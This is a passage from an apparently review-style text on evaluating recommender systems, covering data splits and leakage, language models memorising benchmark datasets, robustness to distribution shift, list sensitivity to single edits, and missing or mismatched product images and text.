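Gusak and colleagues recommend the successive, random and last options. The last item is the practical choice for most purposes because it takes one prediction per user and gives the same test every time. Drawing items at random agrees better with the reference, but researchers need to publish the draw or repeat it several times. The exceptions are the two MovieLens film datasets, where the last item agreed with the reference no better than leave-one-out on the smaller dataset and noticeably worse on the larger.

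These correlations include both good and bad versions of each model. When Gusak and colleagues took only the best version of each and added a simple nearest-neighbour method, leave-one-out ranked the four methods in much the same order as the recommended options did. The large reversals came from the other options. On MovieLens-1M, for example, SASRec ranked first on the successive test and last when it had to predict all later items together. Leave-one-out may therefore be adequate for picking the best of a few well-tuned models, and may disagree with the recommended options mostly on weaker ones. It is much less suitable for estimating how accurate a model will be after release. However, the successive test also replays past data, and the study did not check it against live users.

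The study also gives limited evidence that older training data make recommendations less accurate. A temporal validation set takes up the most recent data before the cutoff, so the model trains on older data. Retraining the chosen SASRec on both the training and validation data raised its NDCG@10 on the successive test from 0.022 to 0.040 for beauty products and from 0.149 to 0.160 for Diginetica. The retrained models had more data as well as newer data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data being newer. Gusak and colleagues advise choosing settings on temporal validation data and then retraining this way.

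### Details that papers leave out

A reader can allow for the effects of a split only if the paper describes it. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) analysed 50 papers from a conference track devoted to making results repeatable. Of these, 29 did not report the type of split, and 11 used random splits. Some of the 29 present software or datasets and may have had no split to report, but the number is still high for a track with this purpose.

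Seventeen of the papers repeated the same earlier study, and nine of those added no new dataset. Repeating a test on the same data can confirm that the original calculation was right, but it will also reproduce any leak in the split between training and test data.

Naming the split is also not enough, because two papers could describe the same split and report very different scores. On Dressipi, with a global temporal split and the last item as target, Volodkevich and colleagues raised SASRec's NDCG@10 from 0.134 to 0.217 just by keeping immediate repeats, where the same item occurs twice in a row. Keeping items that never appeared in the training data, about a third of the targets, lowered it to 0.097.

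In MovieLens-1M, more than half of the ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, and the median user was active for only about an hour. The data look more like questionnaire answers given in one sitting than a history of what people watched. When Volodkevich and colleagues shuffled the ratings that had identical timestamps, SASRec's leave-one-out score fell from 0.186 to 0.169, so part of the original score came from an order that may only reflect how the site stored its data.

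### Language models that have seen the dataset

Splitting data by date cannot prevent leakage if the model was already trained on the whole dataset. This can happen with recommenders built on large language models, because public datasets are on the web and developers train these models on web text. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested nine models on MovieLens-1M, which appeared in 17% of the papers at one leading conference in 2024 and 22% at another. They gave each model a few example records and an identification number, then counted how often it completed the matching record exactly. For records of users' interactions with films, the model had to name the next film in a user's list. They also asked each model to recommend films based on users' histories. The results for five of the nine models show the range.

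| Model | Film records | User profiles | Interactions | NDCG@10 as a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 0.195 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 60.5% | 17.4% | 8.9% | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.136 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

The best conventional recommender in the comparison scored 0.036. Di Palma and colleagues attribute much of the language models' lead to memorisation, since models that had memorised more tended to recommend better. Llama-3.3 70B is a clear exception, as it had memorised less than the 405B model on all three counts but still scored higher. Larger models are also better at most tasks, so the correlation alone cannot show that memorisation produced the scores.

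A remembered interaction can be the answer to a test question, but a remembered film record, such as which number stands for *Toy Story*, does not reveal who liked the film. There is strong evidence that models remember film records. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting 26% of them from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using a program that writes and refines its own prompts. Di Palma and colleagues had extracted 2.7% from the same model with handwritten prompts, so a low rate may only mean that the prompt was poor.

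The results on interactions conflict. The automatic prompts recovered less than 0.1% of the user and rating records, although the earlier study had reported 13% and 6% for that model. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another test, in which three models saw all but the last of a user's interactions and had to supply that one. They succeeded for 0.03% to 0.22% of MovieLens-1M users and had no measurable success on book and beauty data. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so neither low result refutes the 9.4% for GPT-4o. All nine models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are weak evidence of what current models have memorized.

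Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, created a leak to test how it affects scores. They fine-tuned a copy of Vicuna-7B, an open language model, on leaked data by adding a small set of trainable weights and freezing the rest. They then built the same recommenders on the original and on the copy. The leak contained a tenth of the target dataset, including some of its test data, and equal amounts from six unrelated datasets on subjects such as music, news and sports goods. The targets were MovieLens-1M and a set of Amazon book ratings. They measured AUC, the probability that a recommender scores an item the user liked above one the user did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

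With this mixture, AUC rose in six of the 14 combinations of method and dataset and fell in eight. Testing the ingredients separately on MovieLens-1M explained the pattern:

- Leaked data from the target dataset alone raised AUC by 14% to 25% in the three methods tested. TALLRec, which fine-tunes the language model on recommendation instructions, went from 0.70 to 0.88.
- Leaked data from the unrelated datasets alone lowered AUC by 12% to 26%, and TALLRec fell to 0.52, close to guessing.

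The rise came almost entirely from memorization. For BinLLM, a method that adds collaborative filtering data to the prompt, AUC on MovieLens-1M increased by 29% for user-film pairs in the leaked data and by 2.6% for other pairs. The losses depended on the format of the data. Data from Epinions, a product review site, made little difference because they consisted of user histories like those in MovieLens, while music tags and product attributes did much more harm. The losses therefore look like ordinary damage from fine-tuning on unsuitable text, and they would probably occur with private data too.

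A leak can also change which model scores higher. On the book data, BinLLM scored 0.82 and its rival PersonPrompt 0.72 without the mixed leak, but with it BinLLM scored 0.75 and PersonPrompt 0.77. The effects may be smaller in practice, because the web text in a developer's training run contains far more than recommendation logs, which would dilute the leak. They were also smaller in a larger model, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama the mixed leak changed BinLLM's AUC by less than 2% on either dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not try, testing only on interactions from after the language model's release, which would rule out this kind of memory.

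### The case for simpler splits

Leave-one-out and random splits remain common for good reasons. Leave-one-out tests every user, while the global temporal splits in *Time to Split* tested between 10% and 44% of them. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a test on a tenth of the users has a margin of error about three times as wide. Leave-one-out also takes less computation than the successive test, which needs about 108 predictions for each test user on the larger MovieLens dataset. Random splits work even when a dataset has no reliable dates, and Mancino and colleagues consider them appropriate if the task is to fill gaps in a fixed table of ratings. Researchers who use a published split can also compare a new method directly with earlier results.

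Most of these advantages are weaker than they look. Testing more users reduces random error but not the bias from leakage. The argument about computation applies to the successive test but not to predicting the last item, which, like leave-one-out, needs one prediction per user. Results are also harder to compare when papers handle repeats and new items differently, and Mancino and colleagues point out that perhaps nobody knows how an inherited split was made.

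The argument about sample size is stronger, because a global temporal split needs a suitable dataset. On the music service, the cutoff left 8,430 test users and a test period of eight days, which is realistic for a model retrained weekly. On MovieLens-1M, the same rule left 1,210 users and a test period of more than two years. A single cutoff also tests only one transition, and a model that performs well in September may fail in December. Repeating the test with several cutoffs would show how much the result depends on the date. Each test would still combine every change that occurred, so finding out which one reduced performance requires tests that deliberately introduce a specific shift.

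### Items that users never saw

Even without leakage, a replay relies on choices people made from what an earlier system showed them. Suppose the old system offered a viewer ten thrillers and she watched one. A new model recommends a documentary she would have liked better. The log has no reaction to it, so the replay counts the recommendation as a mistake, while a model that repeats the old system's thrillers gets a hit. The test therefore favours models that resemble the system that produced the log.

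The meaning of a logged interaction also varies with the service. Sun notes that a music service often plays a song without offering a choice, and the listener can only skip it. If she doesn't skip it, the log shows that she sat through the song, but not whether she would have preferred another.

Inverse propensity scoring cannot correct for items that the old system never showed, and a later cutoff or a larger log from the same system cannot either. Learning whether the viewer would have watched the documentary requires offering it to her, as online tests do.

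## Recommenders tested on constructed shifts

Researchers isolate the effect of one kind of change by building test sets that differ from the training data only in that way. They also use these sets to compare ordinary recommenders with ones designed to withstand a shift.

### How researchers build a shift

In *Distributionally Robust Graph-based Recommendation System*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) created popularity shift by choosing test interactions so that all items appear about equally often, while the training data keep their usual mix of a few popular items and many rarely chosen ones.

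This test is harsh in two ways. First, it gives unpopular items more weight. Suppose a model finds 20% of the bestsellers that users want and 1% of the other items they want. If bestsellers account for 60% of purchases, its overall recall is 12.4%. If bestsellers are a tenth of the catalogue and every item counts equally, recall drops to 2.9%, even though the model is just as good on each kind of item. Second, an even test set takes a larger share of the records for unpopular items, leaving fewer for training. If it takes six interactions from every item, an item with 20 loses 30% of its records, while an item with 600 loses 1%. Because no real shop sells every item equally often, the result is a stress test and doesn't predict how the model would perform in a shop.

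A few public datasets can be used to study exposure shift because they record reactions to items that no recommender selected. Users rated randomly chosen coats in Coat and randomly chosen songs in Yahoo. KuaiRec, from the video app Kuaishou, contains a block of data in which each user reacted to nearly every video. In *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the app's ordinary log and tested them on this block. LightGCN, a common baseline, had an NDCG@20 of 0.021 on held-out data from the ordinary log and 0.427 on the block. The block is probably an easier test, because it covers fewer videos and each user has many more known favourites, so the higher score does not show that the model did better on unfamiliar data. Such a test can be used to compare two models, but the difference between a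 model's scores on the block and on the ordinary log does not measure the harm from exposure shift.

To test temporal shift, Wang and colleagues trained on the earliest 60% of each user's interactions and tested on the latest 20%. This split has no common cutoff date, so it allows the leakage described in the previous section. The training and test interactions can also be very close in time. On MovieLens-1M, where the median user was active for about an hour, they often come from the same evening.

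Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System*, tested recommenders on two everyday changes. In orders from the food-ordering platform Meituan, they treated weekday orders as ordinary data and weekend orders as shifted, because people spend different amounts at weekends. In restaurant ratings from Yelp, they treated the ratings a user gave after changing location as shifted.

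The table gives one result for each kind of shift. The next part explains the robust methods.

| Shift | Dataset | Measure | Baseline | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even popularity | Yelp2018, business reviews | Recall@20 | LightGCN, 0.022 | DR-GNN, 0.032 |
| Full exposure | KuaiRec, short videos | Recall@20 | LightGCN, 0.112 | DRGO, 0.197 |
| Later period | Food, recipe reviews | Recall@20 | LightGCN, 0.0585 | DR-GNN, 0.0592 |
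| Weekdays to weekends | Meituan, food orders | Recall@50 | COR, 0.037 | DT3OR, 0.042 |
| New location | Yelp, restaurant ratings | Recall@50 | COR, 0.142 | DT3OR, 0.144 |

### Four approaches to robustness

LightGCN treats the log as a graph that links each user to every item they chose. It computes a user's embedding from the embeddings of the linked items, and repeats this several times so that information also passes between users with similar choices. Wang and colleagues' method, DR-GNN, applies distributionally robust optimisation to these links. For each user, it gives more weight to the linked items least similar to the user's current embedding. The weights are proportional to exp(g/α), where g is higher for less similar items and α controls how far the weights can move.

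Suppose a viewer has watched nine thrillers and one documentary. If g/α is −1 for each thriller and 0 for the documentary, the weights are 0.37 and 1, and the documentary's share of the total rises from 10% to 23%. Reweighting cannot help with items the viewer never chose, so DR-GNN also adds links to a few similar items. On Gowalla, a log of visits to places, LightGCN had an NDCG@20 of 0.0369. Adding links alone raised it to 0.0391, reweighting alone to 0.0494, and both together to 0.0517. As with the radius r earlier, the best value of α depended on how far the test data had moved from the training data.

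Invariant methods need data from several environments, but logs rarely have environment labels. *Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Lan and colleagues, 2024) introduces CausalDiffRec, which creates its own environments. A generator adds and removes links to make several altered copies of the log, and is trained to make copies on which the recommender's loss differs widely. A second module infers which environment each copy represents, and the recommender then learns embeddings that should work in all of them. On a version of Yelp2018 with even item popularity, CausalDiffRec had a Recall@20 of 0.0120, compared with 0.0035 for LightGCN. Removing the inference module reduced CausalDiffRec's score to 0.0058. The approach depends on the altered copies resembling the change that later occurs.

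DRGO, from the same research group, addresses a weakness of robust optimisation, which concentrates on the data a model fits worst and therefore also on accidental clicks. When more than 20% of the interactions were fake, LightGCN with robust training did worse than plain LightGCN. DRGO therefore first cleans the embeddings with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove random noise added in small steps. It then sorts users into clusters and trains for the weighting of those clusters on which the model does worst, with a penalty for putting nearly all the weight on one cluster. On the same Yelp2018 test, its Recall@20 was 0.0168 with the diffusion step and 0.0140 without it. Diffusion accounted for about a fifth of the gain over LightGCN on that test and about half on Food.

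The fourth approach, *test-time training*, updates the model after the shift but before anyone knows what users will choose. DT3OR starts from COR, a causal recommender from 2022, and gives it the new features of users and items. It clusters user-item pairs and calculates how likely each pair is to belong to each cluster. It then exaggerates the differences between these probabilities, so that with one typical setting (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), and trains the model to match the result. A second task pulls together the pairs that clearly belong to the same cluster and pushes the clusters apart. Yang and colleagues proved that such updates improve recommendations if they move the model in roughly the same direction as training on users' real choices would. Nobody can check that condition until users have made those choices. The proof, like Farina and Perdomo's, assumes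 a convex loss.

### Do the gains hold up?

All four methods beat LightGCN or COR on the tests their authors built, but the size of the gain varied with the test. DR-GNN raised LightGCN's Recall@20 by 25% to 46% on the four popularity tests, which were the most artificial, and by 8% and 11% on the two exposure tests. It gained 11% and 1% on the two later-period tests, and an older method, APDA, beat it on one of the later-period tests.

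Large percentage gains can also come from a very low baseline. The version of Yelp2018 that Zhao and colleagues used for DRGO has 13,878 businesses, so a random list of 20 would have a recall of about 0.0014. LightGCN's recall of 0.0035 is not far above that. DRGO scored almost five times as high as LightGCN, but it still missed more than 98% of the businesses users wanted, and its recall was 86% lower than the 0.1205 it reached on ordinary test data. DRGO also beat LightGCN on the ordinary data, so some of its advantage may come from being a better recommender in general.

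Results under the same dataset name are often not comparable. On Yelp2018, LightGCN's recall under popularity shift was 0.0221 when Wang and colleagues kept 77,277 users, but 0.0035 in the DRGO study, which kept 8,090. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the ranking of methods also changed. DR-GNN scored 0.0905 against LightGCN's 0.0723 in its own paper, which used over 10 million interactions, but 0.0038 against 0.0049 when the DRGO team ran it on about 355,000. Similarly, CausalDiffRec had a Recall@50 of 0.120 on the location test of Yang and colleagues, below the 0.142 of the older COR. A method may do worse on another team's test because it doesn't generalise, or because that team tuned it less carefully than their own method.

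The reporting also has problems. Yang and colleagues write that they took their baseline scores from the 2022 COR paper, but four of their baselines appeared in 2023 or 2024. The CausalDiffRec paper gives the method's Recall@10 on Food as 0.0281 in one table and 0.0251 in another. The first table gives a higher score, 0.0382, to InvCF, an older invariant method. The second table's scores for LightGCN on KuaiRec match those the first table lists for DR-GNN. There is fairly good evidence that these techniques can improve on LightGCN under popularity shift, but it remains unclear which is best and how much any of them would help on a real platform.

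### Generative recommenders: new combinations or old ones?

Generative recommenders might cope better with change without special training, because items with similar descriptions share parts of their codes. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sorting test cases according to the knowledge each one requires. It compared SASRec, which has one embedding per item, with TIGER, the model in which Rajput and colleagues introduced semantic IDs for recommendation.

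A case counts as *memorisation* if someone in the training data went directly from the user's last item to the target. If a past customer bought a lamp right after a stove, then predicting a lamp for a user who has just bought a stove is such a case. A case counts as *generalisation* if that step is new but the training data support it indirectly, in at least one of these ways:

- Another user chose an earlier item from the history and later the target, with other items in between.
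- Another user chose the two items in reverse order.
- A third item connects them. For example, some customers went from a tent to a stove and others from a stove to a lamp, and the test asks for a lamp after a tent.
- The two items share a neighbour in some other arrangement, such as both having followed a tent.

The last three rules also apply to items up to four places back in the user's history. The table shows NDCG@10 for both kinds of case.

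| Dataset | Memorisation cases | SASRec, memorisation | TIGER, memorisation | SASRec, generalisation | TIGER, generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 5.1% | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Beauty | 8.6% | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Science | 4.0% | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Music | 6.9% | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Office | 4.4% | 0.241 | 0.272 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
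| Steam | 37.4% | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Yelp | 4.2% | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

TIGER was better at generalisation on every dataset except Yelp. SASRec was much better at memorisation on three datasets and slightly better on Science, while TIGER was better on the other three. Both models did far worse when they had to generalise. On Sports, the 5.1% of cases that needed only memorisation accounted for more than half of SASRec's overall score.

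Ding and colleagues then looked to TIGER's item codes to explain its advantage. Suppose the training data contain a step from item (10, 21, 35) to item (7, 1, 4), and the test requires a step from (10, 21, 40) to (7, 1, 9). The pair of items is new, but the model has already seen a step from a code starting with 10, 21 to one starting with 7, 1, so it can predict the first two of the next item's three tokens by repeating a memorised pattern.

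How often this happens depends on how much of the code has to match. More than 99% of test cases had a match on the first token, but that is weak evidence, because 256 first tokens allow only 65,536 pairs and the logs contain roughly 200,000 to 1.8 million interactions. For most kinds of generalisation, only a little over 5% of cases matched on three tokens. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which smaller codebooks, which force more items to share tokens, improved generalisation by 10% on average and reduced memorisation by 8%. Sharing tokens makes the model spread its probability over all items whose codes start alike, which helps with new pairs but hurts with familiar ones.

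This kind of generalisation is narrower than robustness to a distribution shift. The test holds out each user's last item from a single log, so most cases are new combinations of familiar items. Both models scored close to zero on the cases that fit neither category, which include items absent from the training data.

In *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a recommender built on a pretrained language model relied more on its log than TIGER did, even though it already knew what products such as stoves and lamps are for. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, an open language model, to generate the next item on three sets of Amazon reviews. For each user, they listed up to 50 items that had most often directly followed any item in the user's history. The language model took more of its top five recommendations from this list than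 TIGER did, even after they enlarged TIGER to a similar size. It was more accurate than TIGER overall, but in five of six comparisons the improvement was larger for users whose actual next item was on the list.

Kim and colleagues reduced this dependence by also training the model to name, for each item, other items that people often choose around the same time and items with similar descriptions. Recall@5 rose from 0.034 to 0.041 on Sports, from 0.063 to 0.078 on Toys and from 0.061 to 0.073 on Beauty. Averaged over datasets and types of item code, the gain was 40% for users whose target was not on the list and 16% for other users. The researchers could not explain why the language model memorises more, and they tested only Qwen models.

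### When the measures disagree

These experiments all rest on the assumption that a falling score means a worse model. In *SAGE-PAIR*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a case where the scores moved in different directions. They trained a recommender on data from May 22 to 26 in KuaiSAR-v2, another Kuaishou log, then tested it on May 27 and May 28 without updating it.

| | May 27 | May 28 |
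|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,122 | 12,443 |
| Videos | 482,929 | 465,784 |
| Share of shown videos clicked | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| AUC, averaged over users | 0.553 | 0.547 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.645 | 0.648 |

Only 48.8% of the users and 29.0% of the videos on May 28 had also appeared the day before. The mix of video categories barely changed, so a platform that monitored only categories would have missed the large shift in individual videos. Many of the users and videos that were absent the day before may have appeared between May 22 and 26, so these figures do not measure how many were new to the model. Nor is a single pair of days enough to tell whether this much turnover is unusual for a video app.

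AUC and log loss both got worse, but NDCG@10 rose slightly. The three metrics measure different things. AUC depends only on the order of clicked and unclicked videos, while log loss ignores the order and increases when the model gives a low probability to what happened. NDCG also depends on how many clicks there were. A small example reproduces the pattern with a model that makes identical predictions on two days.

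| Video | Predicted chance of a click | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | clicked | clicked |
| B | 0.6 | not clicked | not clicked |
| C | 0.4 | not clicked | clicked |
| D | 0.3 | clicked | clicked |

AUC falls from 0.50 to 0.33 because on day 2 only one of the three clicked videos ranks above B. Log loss rises from 0.75 to 0.85 because the model gave C only a 40% chance of a click. NDCG rises from 0.88 to 0.91 because, when three of four videos are clicked, even a bad order scores fairly high. A random order would average an NDCG of 0.79 on day 1 and 0.90 on day 2, so the model's lead over a random order almost disappears even though its NDCG rises.

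Zeng and colleagues likewise attribute the rise in NDCG to changes in the videos on offer and in the click rate. The click rate rose by only half a percentage point, but the number of videos per user fell from about 121 to 94, and a random order tends to score higher on shorter lists. Comparing each day's NDCG with that of a random order would help show whether the model got better or the test got easier.

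The model was weak from the start on the other two measures. Its AUC was close to 0.5 on both days, which is what random guessing would give. Predicting the previous day's click rate for every video on May 28 would have produced a log loss of 0.6920, slightly better than the model's 0.6924. A platform needs accurate click probabilities if it multiplies them by advertisers' bids, but only the right order if it just sorts videos.

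Zeng and colleagues then left the model unchanged and added a small correction based on each video's past click and like rates. They fitted the correction to data from May 27 and adjusted it using the outcomes of 0.5% of the interactions on May 28. Over the following three days, NDCG@10 was 0.632 with the correction and 0.602 without it. Both versions ranked the same videos for the same users, so an easier test cannot explain this difference, though it could explain the one between May 27 and May 28.

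## Recommenders trained or served on altered and incomplete data

The tests so far changed which users, items or dates appeared in a model's data. Data can also be noisy or incomplete, as when a log includes an accidental click or a product page is missing its photograph.

### One edit to the log

A small edit can change what users see without changing a model's accuracy. To measure this, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, trained each model twice, once on the original log and once with a single interaction deleted, added or replaced. They then compared the two models' ranked lists for every test case. *Rank List Sensitivity* is the average similarity of these pairs of lists:

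RLS = (1 / number of test cases) × the sum of sim(A, B) over all test cases.

A is the original model's list and B is the other model's list. Despite the name, a higher value means a more stable model.

They used two measures of similarity. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of items in both lists by the number in either. Two top-10 lists that share six items contain 14 different items between them, so their similarity is 6/14 = 0.43. This measure ignores order. *Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) includes it by comparing the lists at every depth d:

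RBO(A, B) = (1 − p) × the sum over d of p^(d−1) × (number of items in the top d of both lists) / d.

With the recommended p of 0.9, swapping the first two items of a list lowers the score by 0.1, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by about 0.005.

The experiment covered four sequential models and four datasets: music plays, visits to places, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. Each dataset held between 134,000 and 1.3 million interactions. Deleting one random interaction from one user's history changed every user's recommendation list. On the visits dataset, the average RBO was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. Accuracy hardly changed. In the comparison Oh and colleagues report, no model's Recall@10 changed by more than 0.0032.

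The RBO figures are hard to interpret. Oh and colleagues write that two random orders score about 0.5, but their formula with p = 0.9 gives about 0.01 for 1,000 items. The published scores therefore probably weight lower ranks more heavily than the formula does, and Jaccard scores are a better guide to what users see.

One interaction can have such a wide effect because models learn in small steps. An edit changes one step, which changes the starting point of the next, and the difference grows over many passes through the log. Training also rewards a model only for ranking the right next item highly, so the other items can change position with little effect on the training loss. Early edits affect more of the later steps. For LatentCross, one of the four models, the average RBO was 0.86 after deleting a random user's first interaction and 0.96 after deleting a random user's last.

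Oh and colleagues used this pattern to find the most disruptive edit. Their method, CASPER, links each interaction to the same user's next one and to the next one with the same item. It then edits the interaction that leads, directly or indirectly, to the most others. In the camping shop's log, Ana's tent purchase leads to all 12 others. Deleting the interaction selected by CASPER lowered the RBO of LatentCross to 0.67, compared with 0.93 for a random deletion. The same method made almost no difference to an LSTM, an older type of sequential network, which used only each user's latest 50 interactions.

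Deleting an interaction changed recommendations most for users who already received poor ones. When Oh and colleagues grouped LatentCross's users by recommendation accuracy, the bottom fifth kept fewer of their top ten items than the top fifth did, regardless of how the deleted interaction was chosen. They cite a similar result for classifiers, where removing one training example mostly affected low-confidence predictions.

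These results do not show that one click matters more than the ordinary randomness of training. Oh and colleagues fixed all random choices, so that two runs on the same log would produce identical models. When a platform retrains normally, the starting values and the order of examples also change, and these changes alone can alter the lists. Measuring that effect would require training several models on the same unedited log and comparing their lists. Without this baseline, the safer conclusion is that many different models fit a log about equally well, and that a tiny change, such as deleting one person's data at their request, can determine which one training produces.

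### Making the lists more stable

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, tried to reduce the effect by training a finished model further.

1. The finished model ranks the items for every training case, and the method stores the top of each list as a reference.
2. In each round of further training, the method picks 1% of the interactions at random and deletes them, replaces their items or inserts new interactions before them.
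3. The model learns to predict the next item from the edited log, with a penalty for departing from the reference lists.

For two neighbouring items in the upper half of a reference list, the penalty is max(s(lower) − s(higher) + 0.1, 0), where s is the model's new score. Suppose the list ranks a stove just above a lamp. If the stove now scores 0.8 and the lamp 0.9, the penalty is 0.2, but if they score 0.9 and 0.7, it is zero. A similar term discourages the model from ranking items in the lower half above those in the upper half.

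The table shows the Jaccard similarity of top-10 lists after random deletion of 0.1% of the interactions.

| Model | Music, original | Music, FINEST | Places, original | Places, FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.659 | 0.273 | 0.651 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.482 | 0.354 | 0.508 |
| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.590 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

The two lists shared roughly three to five of their ten items without FINEST and about six to eight with it. Recall@10 on the music data also rose, by 0.017 to 0.025. Most of the added stability came from the penalty. For BERT4Rec on the music data with CASPER's deletions, the penalty alone raised the similarity from 0.316 to 0.435, random edits alone to 0.366, and the two together to 0.476.

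The results for the original models repeat the 2022 finding with larger edits. The same four researchers ran both studies and reused three of the datasets, so this is not an independent replication. FINEST keeps a model's recommendations close to its earlier lists, so it might also slow the model's response when users' tastes really change. Tests with artificial edits cannot reveal this.

### Products without a picture or a description

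Multimodal recommenders also depend on product pages, which are often incomplete. In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, Yang and Zhang (2026) found that in data from Amazon, 34% and 48% of products in two departments had no description, and 26% to 41% of products in four others had no image.

The simplest model they tested, MM-SASRec, represents a product as a sum:

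item embedding = learned item embedding + image embedding + text embedding.

A missing image or text adds zero. A model that has learned to rely on the full sum does badly when part of it disappears. *Modality dropout* prepares the model by removing content during training:

1. For each user history in a training batch, the method decides at random whether to remove the images, with a probability of 0.3.
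2. It makes a separate decision about the text, with the same probability.
3. It sets the removed embeddings to zero for every item in that history.
4. The model predicts the next item as usual. After training, it uses all the content available.

The model therefore receives 49% of histories with both kinds of content, 42% with only one and 9% with neither. Yang and Zhang remove content from a whole history at once because real gaps tend to come in blocks, for instance when an image server fails.

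They measured robustness by *retention*, the hit rate with content missing divided by the hit rate with all available content. The hit rate is the percentage of users whose next item appears in the top ten. The table shows four models on Amazon's scientific products, before and after all text was removed.

| Model | All content | No text | Retention | All content, with dropout | No text, with dropout | Retention, with dropout |
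|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IISAN | 6.43 | 1.13 | 18% | 6.15 | 3.44 | 56% |
| MISSRec | 13.53 | 5.80 | 43% | 13.27 | 9.31 | 70% |
| fMRLRec | 4.83 | 4.54 | 94% | 4.79 | 4.75 | 99% |
| MM-SASRec | 6.18 | 2.45 | 40% | 6.31 | 5.22 | 83% |

Dropout helped all four models, but the share of performance a model keeps when content is missing is a poor basis for choosing between them. MISSRec found fewer than half as many wanted items without text as with it, but still more than fMRLRec found with all its content.

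In a harsher test, each image and each text had a 95% chance of removal, so about 90% of products lost both. MM-SASRec retained 61% of its hit rate with dropout and 22% without it. The model had to rely almost entirely on the learned item embeddings, and training on histories without any content had probably prepared it for this. These two figures come from one model on one group of products. Dropout improved robustness in 11 of the 16 combinations of four models and four Amazon domains. When all content was available, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4% to a gain of 6.5%, and the two largest losses came with IISAN.

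### Filling in the gaps

Developers can estimate missing content from what remains instead of teaching a model to cope without it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *I3-MRec*. MoDiCF fills gaps with a diffusion model. Their own method, I3-MRec, treats images, text and sound as separate environments and uses invariant learning to find preferences that hold whichever kind of content is available. They removed content from half the test items and, in a harder version, also from 30% of the training items. The table shows Recall@20 on Amazon's baby products.

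| Model | Treatment of missing content | Gaps in testing only | Gaps in training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | uses no content | 0.0687 | 0.0687 |
| LATTICE | none | 0.0632 | 0.0542 |
| SMORE | none | 0.0792 | 0.0712 |
| MoDiCF | fills gaps | 0.0798 | 0.0724 |
| I3-MRec | learns to cope with gaps | 0.0815 | 0.0744 |

When given incomplete content, seven of the nine multimodal models not designed to handle it scored below LightGCN, which uses no content. This was true even when the models had been trained on complete data.

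MoDiCF kept 98% of its accuracy with gaps in 10% of items but lost nearly 20% with larger gaps. I3-MRec lost 12% with gaps in 90% of items. This advantage is modest, was reported by the team that built I3-MRec, and depends on the baseline. Another study that used the same baby products, discussed below, reports a Recall@20 of 0.0754 for LightGCN, which is higher than I3-MRec's score in the harder test.

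Filling gaps has a basic limit, because an estimate can contain only what the remaining content predicts. A description that mentions a red jacket can help a model guess the colour in the missing photograph, but not the cut if the text leaves it out. *CalRec* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses. Most methods estimate each missing embedding without checking that it relates to the product's other content as a real one would. They also aim to reproduce the missing content, and the result may not help to rank products.

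Yang and Zhang tried a method that needs less computation, training a model's image and text components to predict each other. On beauty products, adding it to dropout raised MM-SASRec's retention, a measure of robustness, from 90% to 98%, but the model found fewer wanted products. Its hit rate fell from 0.63% to 0.52% with all content and from 0.57% to 0.51% without text.

### Wrong pictures and mismatched text

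Wrong content can do more harm than missing content because nothing in the data marks it as wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Recommendation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon baby-product listing that combines a photograph of a bracelet kit with a description of stickers for babies' clothes.

*Beyond Modality Harmony* (Liu, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) created such errors by shuffling the images of up to 30% of products in both training and testing. Its method, OrthoRec, splits each content embedding into a part parallel to the item's embedding from the log and a part perpendicular to it. OrthoRec shrinks the perpendicular part by an amount that depends on how much the content and the log disagree, then rescales the result to the original length. For example, if the log's embedding points along the first axis, a content embedding of (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). Halving the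 perpendicular part gives (3, 2), and restoring the length gives about (4.2, 2.8).

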